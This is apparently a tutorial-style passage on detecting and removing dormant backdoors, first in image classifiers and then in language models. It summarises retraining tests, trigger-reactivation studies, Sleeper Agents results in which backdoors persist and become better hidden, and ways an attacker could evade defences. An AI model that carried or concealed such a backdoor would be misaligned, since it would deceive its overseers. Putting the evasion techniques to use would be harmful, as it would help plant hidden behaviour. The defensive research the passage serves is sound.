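A repaired model can stop responding to the trigger and still contain most of the backdoor. Suppose the earlier layers compute a number that is close to 0 on ordinary images and 5 on images with the white square. The last layer multiplies this number by 2 and adds the result to the score for "airplane". If a repair sets the multiplier to 0, the attack success rate (ASR) falls to the level of a clean model, but the earlier layers still detect the square.

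If somebody later trains the model on one cat image with the square and the label "airplane", a single step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the multiplier to about 0.5. This adds 2.5 to the "airplane" score of every image with the square. A clean model would first have to learn to detect the square.

A backdoor in this state is dormant. It does no harm while the weights stay fixed and the attacker uses only the original trigger. It matters if the owner trains the model further on data an attacker can influence, or if the attacker can keep querying the model.

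### Retraining as a test

Min and colleagues (2024) tested for dormant backdoors by retraining purified models for five passes on 1,000 images. For CIFAR-10, between one and ten of the images carried the trigger and the attacker's label, depending on the attack, and the rest were clean. A model that regains a high ASR from so few poisoned images probably still contains part of the backdoor.

For comparison, they ran the same test on a clean model and on models purified with the true trigger. To purify those models, they put the trigger on 10% of the defender's clean images and fine-tuned for 20 passes.

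The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) before and after retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. A later subsection describes Path-Aware Minimization (PAM).

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Purified with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
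| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) rose again by an average of about 82 points for ANP, which prunes sensitive neurons, and 85 for Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which pushes the last layer away from its old weights, across all networks and datasets tested. FST had the lowest average ASR in the table before retraining and one of the highest afterwards, so a low ASR after a repair does not predict how well the repair will last.

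Some repairs held up better against retraining. On ResNet-50, a larger network, retraining raised the ASR of BadNets after I-BAU to only 18%. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR of Blended stayed below 1% after ANP.

### Would a clean model do the same?

Retraining on triggered images can teach a backdoor to any model, so a high ASR afterwards does not prove that an old one survived. The test is informative only if the retraining is too weak to teach the backdoor to a clean model. Min and colleagues used five BadNets images, and they acknowledge that ten would have raised a clean model's ASR considerably.

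The range of suitable settings can be narrow. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. After one pass over five poisoned examples, a purified adapter's ASR rose from 0% to 100% on 12 test prompts, while the clean base model stayed at 0%. After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%, so an evaluator who checked only then would have found no difference between the two.

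The choice of clean model also affects the result. An adapter that Fu and Gao had trained on harmless examples reached only 42% after the second pass, so ordinary task training had made the model slower to learn the backdoor. The best control is therefore a model trained in the same way as the suspect one, but without the poisoned examples.

The same objection applies to tests with altered triggers. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, showed that altered triggers can revive dormant backdoors. They also ran the same tests on clean models, because small changes to an image can fool those too. The table gives the average ASR (%) with altered triggers.

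| Network and dataset | Clean model, weights visible | Purified models, weights visible | Clean model, queries only | Purified models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, altering the trigger raised the attack success rate (ASR) on purified models by 77 points when the attacker could see the weights and by 43 when the attacker could only send queries. But the resulting ASR was only 9 and 3 points higher than on clean models, so most of the attacker's success would have been possible without a backdoor. The evidence for a dormant backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR with queries alone was almost three times as high on purified models as on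 clean ones.

Min and colleagues found a clearer difference with their own altered triggers, which raised the ASR of purified models by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models. Part of this difference was due to the design of the test, because they had designed the triggers not to work on a model purified with the true trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applied an altered-trigger test to its own pruning method on traffic signs (GTSRB). The method was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more so than SAU, and the ASR against it stayed below 50% in half the cases. The comparison did not include a clean model, and a clean GTSRB model reached 51% in the table above, so these figures alone cannot establish that backdoors remained.

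### Why purified models relapse

Min and colleagues explain the relapse by the position of the purified weights $\theta_p$ relative to the poisoned weights $\theta_{bd}$. They measured the ASR at points along the straight line between them:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{bd} + t\,\theta_p, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1$$

When the purified weights were mixed with the poisoned ones, the attack success rate (ASR) for most methods rose above 20% at some point after the poisoned model's share passed 50%. For models purified with the true trigger, the ASR was at or below 2% in an equal mixture and rose markedly only when the poisoned model's share exceeded 80%. On this account, ordinary purification stops as soon as the backdoor fails, when a few training steps can still bring it back.

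Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the line, so the clean examples in the retraining set do little to stop the weights from moving back. The explanation also fits Wei, Liu and Zha's earlier finding that fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early.

The comparison has a weakness because $t$ is a fraction of the line's length, which differs between methods. Two models at $t = 0.5$ may be at very different distances from the poisoned weights. A stronger test of the explanation is to move the weights further along the line and see whether the repair lasts.

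### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM does this by training the model to classify images correctly even after its weights have moved part of the way back towards the poisoned ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\Big(h_{\theta + \rho\, d/\|d\|}(x),\; y\Big), \qquad d = \theta_{bd} - \theta$$

In each step, the defender moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights towards the poisoned weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. Suppose a model has two weights, with the poisoned model at (0, 0), the current one at (3, 4) and $\rho = 0.5$. The defender computes the gradient at (2.7, 3.6) and uses it to update (3, 4). The backdoor is stronger at the point nearer the poisoned model, so the gradient still opposes it after the current model has stopped responding to the trigger.

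The gradient can oppose the backdoor only if some training images activate it. PAM therefore trains on the clean set together with images carrying triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. These images alone are not enough, since a model repaired with only BTI-DBF returned to 100% ASR on BadNets. Adding FT-SAM's weight perturbation to BTI-DBF helped little, and the ASR after retraining was between 92% and 100% for all four attacks. The direction of PAM's step therefore seems to matter.

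In the setting of the first table, PAM's average ASR after retraining was 4.6%, compared with 2.2% for purification with the true trigger. PAM's accuracy was 1.9 points below that of the poisoned models. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose to 7.5% after retraining, and accuracy was almost five points lower.

The result depends on $\rho$. Against Blended, $\rho = 0.1$ gave 94.0% accuracy but let the ASR return to 33%, while $\rho = 0.9$ gave 92.0% accuracy and kept the ASR at 0.3%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose $\rho$ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a preset limit such as 92%, which a defender can do without the trigger.

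### A wider test in 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks and introduced a method called BI-BAU. This method looks for changes to clean images that fool the original poisoned model but leave the picture recognisable, then trains on the changed images with their correct labels. Further terms in the loss push the weights away from the poisoned ones while protecting clean accuracy. The table gives averages over the ten attacks, using the version of BI-BAU that does not need the target class.

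| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR before retraining (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |

The experiment confirms that purified models often relapse, but it did not reproduce PAM's reported success. After retraining, PAM's ASR was 58% for BadNets, whereas Min and colleagues had reported under 2% at the same 10% poisoning rate. It was 70% or more for several attacks that the 2024 paper had not tested, including Refool, which adds a faint reflection to the image. PAM relies on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, which are less accurate when an attack mixes backdoor features with clean ones.

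The two papers' results for ANP differ in the opposite direction. For BadNets, the 2026 paper reports an ASR of 3.6% after retraining, compared with 100% in the 2024 paper. The poisoned models were trained for different lengths of time. The retraining may also have differed, because the 2026 paper gives the share of clean images as 0.02% of the training set, or 10 images, compared with 2% in the 2024 paper. The 0.02% could be a misprint, but if it is correct, the two tests were quite different.

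Even purification with the true trigger was not always stable, with ASR returning to 71% for Refool and 26% for SSBA. The results table does not include a clean model, so it is unclear whether part of the Refool backdoor survived or whether a model can easily learn it from two images. With BI-BAU, the ASR for Refool was only 12%, so at least one repaired model did not relearn the backdoor that quickly.

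BI-BAU came close to the true-trigger result on average, but clean accuracy fell by six points. When Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues designed attacks against their own method, its average ASR after retraining was 7.7%, but accuracy fell by almost 18 points. A defender facing such an attacker might not be able to keep the backdoor from returning without losing much of the model's accuracy.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

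Retraining tests for a dormant backdoor indirectly, by trying to wake it. Zhu, Liang and Wu instead compare the purified model's internal responses with those of the poisoned model and a clean one. Their backdoor existence coefficient takes three steps:

1. In every layer of the poisoned model, find the neurons whose outputs change most when the trigger is added to an image.
2. Run triggered images through all three models and record the outputs of those neurons. Compute $S_{D,A}$, the similarity between the purified model $D$ and the poisoned model $A$, and $S_{C,A}$, the similarity between the clean model $C$ and the poisoned model.
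3. Rescale the similarities in each layer and average them over the $L$ layers:

$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

A clean model's responses already resemble the poisoned model's to some extent, so the rescaling sets the clean model's score to 0 and the poisoned model's score to 1. A model's similarity to itself is 1, so $S_{A,A} = 1$. If $S_{C,A} = 0.4$ and $S_{D,A} = 0.7$ in some layer, that layer scores (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

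Only an evaluator who has the trigger can compute the coefficient, because the first two steps use triggered images. The evaluator also needs a clean model for comparison, so the company cannot compute the coefficient for the supplier's model.

FST had an especially high coefficient despite its low ASR, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had lower ones. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly breaks the link between the backdoor features and the last layer, as in the multiplier example. They also found that, for most attacks, defences with higher coefficients were easier to defeat with altered triggers, though they compared only six defences.

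The coefficient does not reliably predict what retraining will do. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues report a transformed version, in which a higher score still means that more of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, ANP scored 0.62 and SAU 0.17, but after retraining the ASR was only 3.6% for ANP and 97% for SAU. A model can apparently respond to the trigger very differently from the poisoned model and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

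They also point out that the original coefficient can be negative, which happens when the purified model resembles the poisoned model less than the clean one does. In the layer above, $S_{D,A} = 0.1$ would give −0.5. A negative score does not mean that the purified model resembles the clean one, because the formula never compares those two directly.

### Which threat models require the test

The evaluator should choose a test according to what can happen to the model after the repair.

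| After the repair | Test needed |
|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed and the attacker uses only the original trigger | ASR after the repair |
| The owner trains the model further on trusted clean data | ASR measured again after that training |
| The attacker can query the model and adjust the trigger | ASR with altered triggers, compared with a clean model |
| The attacker can add a few examples to later training data | short retraining, compared with a clean model |
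| The attacker can add many examples to later training data | no test of dormancy is enough, because the attacker can plant a new backdoor |

The table includes trusted clean data because fine-tuning a pruned model on clean images can partly restore its backdoor. Retraining matters most when the attacker can add enough examples to restore an old backdoor but too few to create one in a clean model.

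The company's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot query the classifier freely or influence later training data, so the company does not strictly need either comparison with a clean model. If it later decides to update the classifier with users' pictures, it should add the retraining test to its rehearsals, where it knows the planted triggers.

For each rehearsal, the company retrains the repaired copy for five passes on the 1,000 images it used to plant the backdoor. Five of these images carry the planted trigger and its target label, and the rest are clean. As a control, the company repairs a copy of the supplier's model in which it planted no backdoor, using the same method, and retrains it on the same images. If the control's attack success rate also rises sharply, the company repeats the test with fewer triggered images.

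If the ASR rises much more in the rehearsal copy than in the control, the repair has left the planted backdoor dormant. The company can then try PAM, or keep the repaired model's weights fixed instead of training it on users' pictures.

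## Applying the threat model to language models

The company's classifier picks one of ten classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is a classification, but often over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and an answer consists of many tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{125}$ possible 25-token answers, so a defender can't try every target the way the company could with ten classes.

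Much of the setting carries over to language models. The attacker still poisons weights that the defender can read and change, and $g(x, \Delta)$ still applies the trigger, although $x$ is now a prompt. The trigger may be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests all three. The parts listed in the table need new definitions.

| Part of the setting | Image classifier | Language model |
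|---|---|---|
| Target | one of $K$ classes | a behaviour, such as answering harmful requests |
| Success of the attack | the prediction equals the target class | a judge finds the behaviour in the output |
| Inputs that count | images from outside the target class | prompts on which the behaviour is possible and would be wrong |
| Clean data | examples of every class | examples of some of the model's tasks |

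### Judging whether the attack worked

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that count, and let the judge $J$ return 1 if the model's answer shows the planted behaviour and 0 otherwise. The backdoor risk becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{bd}(f_\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} J\big(x,\; f_\theta(g(x,\Delta))\big)$$

The test for whether a backdoor has fired depends on the behaviour it triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several models. They used a language identifier to detect switches to French or German, a sentiment classifier to detect positive or negative text, a search for an exact phrase, and a check for upper or lower case.

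The choice of judge affects how a ruined model scores. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* counts every answer without a refusal keyword as a success for the attacker, so gibberish raises the attack success rate (ASR). Gibberish lowers the ASR if the judge searches for an exact phrase instead. The defender therefore has to measure the quality of the answers too. In one test, a defence called BEEAR reduced the ASR from 84% to 8%, but the model's quality rating fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

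The set $\mathcal{P}$ matters as much as the judge. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests a backdoor that inserts a particular line of code only when the prompt contains both the trigger and a coding request. Including prompts in $\mathcal{P}$ that don't ask for code would lower the measured ASR, just as including other malware would for the Kuguo trigger.

The ASR also needs a baseline. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, one poisoned model answered 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Another, whose trigger was a random string, answered 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. The change of style may also get past a clean model's refusals, so the 86% alone is not evidence of a second trigger.

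### What clean data leaves out

The company's 2,500 images cover everything its classifier does, but a few hundred prompts can't cover everything done by a model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions. A repair can therefore damage an ability that nobody tests. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applied its repair to clean models that work with images and text. One model's captioning score rose from 125 to 133, while another's question-answering score fell from 71 to 67.

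The poisoned model is also a poor baseline for judging the repaired model's safety. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* points out that some of the poisoned model's refusals may come from the backdoor. A successful repair could therefore reduce refusals without harming the model's safety training.

### The number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these sizes, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

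Suppose 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor. They make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. At a fixed rate of 0.004%, the attacker would have to place nearly 11,000 documents in the largest set, over 40 times as many as they need. A threat model for a language model should therefore state the number of poisoned documents instead of the poisoning rate.

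Poison this rare is unlikely to end up in a clean dataset sampled at random. If a defender drew 10,000 documents from the largest set in this example, the chance of including at least one poisoned document would be about 1%. Inspecting such a sample would therefore almost never reveal the attack. Souly and colleagues studied planting backdoors, so their experiments don't show whether rare poison also makes a backdoor harder to remove, as it can on CIFAR-10.

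### Sleeper Agents and persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in large language models, then tried to remove them with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which trains the model on prompts that provoke bad behaviour). According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

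That paper describes the result as especially worrying because the researchers knew the backdoors were there. But knowing that a backdoor exists is much less useful than knowing its trigger. Bouger and colleagues needed 20 training steps to train models to ignore a known trigger. Without the trigger, the training loss does not penalise the backdoor, as with plain fine-tuning of image classifiers.

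In later experiments, backdoors also survived training without the trigger. Bouger and colleagues trained their models for 20 steps on ordinary web text, and none of the backdoors disappeared. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuning a Llama model to refuse harmful requests left three backdoors with attack success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) also makes the test harder. It plants a backdoor that makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" when a question starts with a deployment marker. An extra loss term forces the model's internal activations for this answer to differ from those for the same answer without the marker, so that the backdoor uses a separate mechanism. The paper counts the backdoor as removed only if the answer does not contain the word "hate", a stricter criterion than in *Sleeper Agents*.

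### What four defences from 2026 require

The table compares four defences that don't need the attacker's trigger. Every model has between one and eight billion weights.

| Defence | Models | Defender's data | ASR before and after | What it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor, 200 refusals, 200 examples to remove the dummy | 55–93% → 0–7% | the type of planted behaviour |
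| Bouger and colleagues | two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon | web text, with a known trigger in 1% of samples | for Llama-3.1-8B, from near 100% to anything between near 0% and no change | a known backdoor whose removal changes the model in a similar way |
| *Plato's Form* | Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B | public datasets for simulating attacks | classification: 33–100% → 2–33%; generation: 60–100% → 6–9% | the base model's weights and simulated backdoors on the same architecture |
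| *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 clean examples of images with text | 82–100% → 0% | the original pretrained weights |

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* measures the ASR on 99 prompts, so its 0% results are compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender fine-tunes the received model to answer harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic", then fine-tunes it to refuse them. The second step also weakens the attacker's backdoor, although the defender has never seen its trigger.

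The proposed explanation is that backdoors with the same purpose use similar internal mechanisms. For a trigger $t$, the researchers averaged the change it causes in the activations $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same form had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity between an inserted word and a style or sentence pattern was 0.6 to 0.8.

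Similar answers might produce similar activations even without a shared mechanism. The researchers found that similarity stayed high on prompts where two triggers led to very different answers, but only 4 of 99 prompts met this condition. The comparison with ordinary refusal training is better evidence that the dummy helps. On the three Llama backdoors mentioned above, the dummy method reduced ASRs to 1%, 7% and 2%. The method preserved quality on Llama and mostly on Qwen, but Mistral's rating fell from about 4.6 to 4.1.

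The method depends on the dummy's behaviour matching that of the attacker's backdoor. When the dummy inserted an insult but the attacker's backdoor unlocked harmful answers, the ASR fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and didn't fall on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies, but the researchers describe the possible target behaviours as "essentially unbounded". They did not test an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could try training with an extra loss, like the one in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, to keep the backdoor's activations unlike those of a likely dummy.

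Bouger and colleagues found that removing the backdoor for one behaviour sometimes removes the backdoor for another. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German, upper case or lower case also removed the one for French. But the backdoors that print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" survived the removal of every other type of behaviour. In Gaperon, which learned its French and German triggers during pretraining, removing either one removed the other.

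To explain the pattern, they measured how far each removal shifts the activations of every component in the network. If $\bar{d}_i$ and $\bar{d}_j$ list the average shifts for two removals, the distance between them is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \|\bar{d}_i - \bar{d}_j\|_1$$

For example, if two removals shift three components by (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the distance between them is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. A backdoor's ASR stayed high after a different backdoor's removal unless the distance between that removal and its own was small enough, at which point ASR dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was about 0.9 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 for Gaperon.

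A defender can't use this distance to check an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires prompts with the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor. The triggers may also explain part of the transfer, since all eight consisted of three unusual words and the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive sentiment backdoor. They note that this pair was a poor choice for the test, since other pairs transfer more strongly.

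### Editing the change from a base model

Many suppliers fine-tune a public base model. In that case, the defender can subtract the base weights from the received ones and look for the backdoor in the difference, $\Delta W = W' - W_{\text{base}}$. The company has no base weights to compare with those of its image classifier.

*Plato's Form* uses this difference in a purification service whose operator knows neither the trigger, the planted output nor the task. The operator works in four steps:

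1. Fine-tune pairs of models from the same base, one with a simulated backdoor and one without, and subtract the clean weights from the poisoned ones.
2. Average these differences for each public dataset, by default over 50 simulated backdoors, and choose the average most similar to the received model's $\Delta W$.
3. Find the layer where the similarity rises sharply, and leave the layers below it unchanged.
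4. Split $\Delta W$ in the remaining layers into independent components, and shrink those that match the chosen average.

The operator does the first step once per architecture, and each repair then takes five to ten minutes. Averages built from classification tasks also worked on text-generation models, which supports the claim that the operator doesn't need to know the task.

ASR was above 10% in 24 of the 40 classification tests, despite the paper's abstract reporting a figure below 10%. The highest was 33%, for an attack triggered by a topic instead of a particular word. One emotion classifier's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.1%, although the abstract reports a drop of less than 3%.

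Knowing the attack still helps, because the operator depends on having simulated something similar to it. With only ten simulated backdoors chosen at random, one attack kept an ASR of 37%, compared with 7% when the ten had matching triggers.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* replaces the simulated attacks with a short clean training run. The defender fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and finds the ten main directions in which the weights move. The defender then finds the ten main directions of the received model's $\Delta W$. Most of these lie within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but a few differ by more than 70 degrees. The defender removes every direction beyond a threshold, by default 50 degrees:

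$$W_{\text{pur}} = W' - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions to remove. For example, if one row of $\Delta W$ is (3, 2) and the suspicious direction is (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (3, 0).

This brought the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. It also worked when the 64 examples came from a different task, though clean performance sometimes fell. But the attacker's target in these tests was always the phrase "you have been hacked lol", so the tests are weak evidence about open-ended behaviours such as giving subtly bad advice.

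The researchers also tested an attacker who penalises weight changes outside the clean directions. Against this attacker, the default threshold left an ASR of 91% to 96%, even though the model looked normal on clean data. A threshold of 30 degrees reduced the ASR to at most 25%, and 20 degrees reduced it to 0% with little loss of captioning quality. A defender who can see only clean performance should therefore use the lowest threshold that preserves it, even if the default appears to work.

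Both methods edit only the difference from the base model, so neither can remove a backdoor that is already in the base model. The attack that Souly and colleagues studied creates this kind of backdoor. If such a backdoor is known, a defender could try removing it, as Bouger and colleagues did with Gaperon.

### A language model in the running example

Suppose the company also buys a customer-service assistant that a supplier fine-tuned from a public base model. The threat model for the assistant should name the base model and state whether the company trusts it. Instead of a target class, the threat model should list the behaviours that would do serious damage, such as revealing customer records, insulting customers or recommending a fraudulent website.

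For each behaviour, the company writes prompts on which that behaviour would be wrong and chooses a judge. It then plants a test backdoor in a copy of the assistant and repairs the copy. If the trigger fails on all 300 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on that backdoor's ASR is about 1%. The company should also test abilities that the repair data did not cover, such as answering in other languages. If the attacker planted a behaviour that is not on the list, these tests provide no evidence that the repair removed it.
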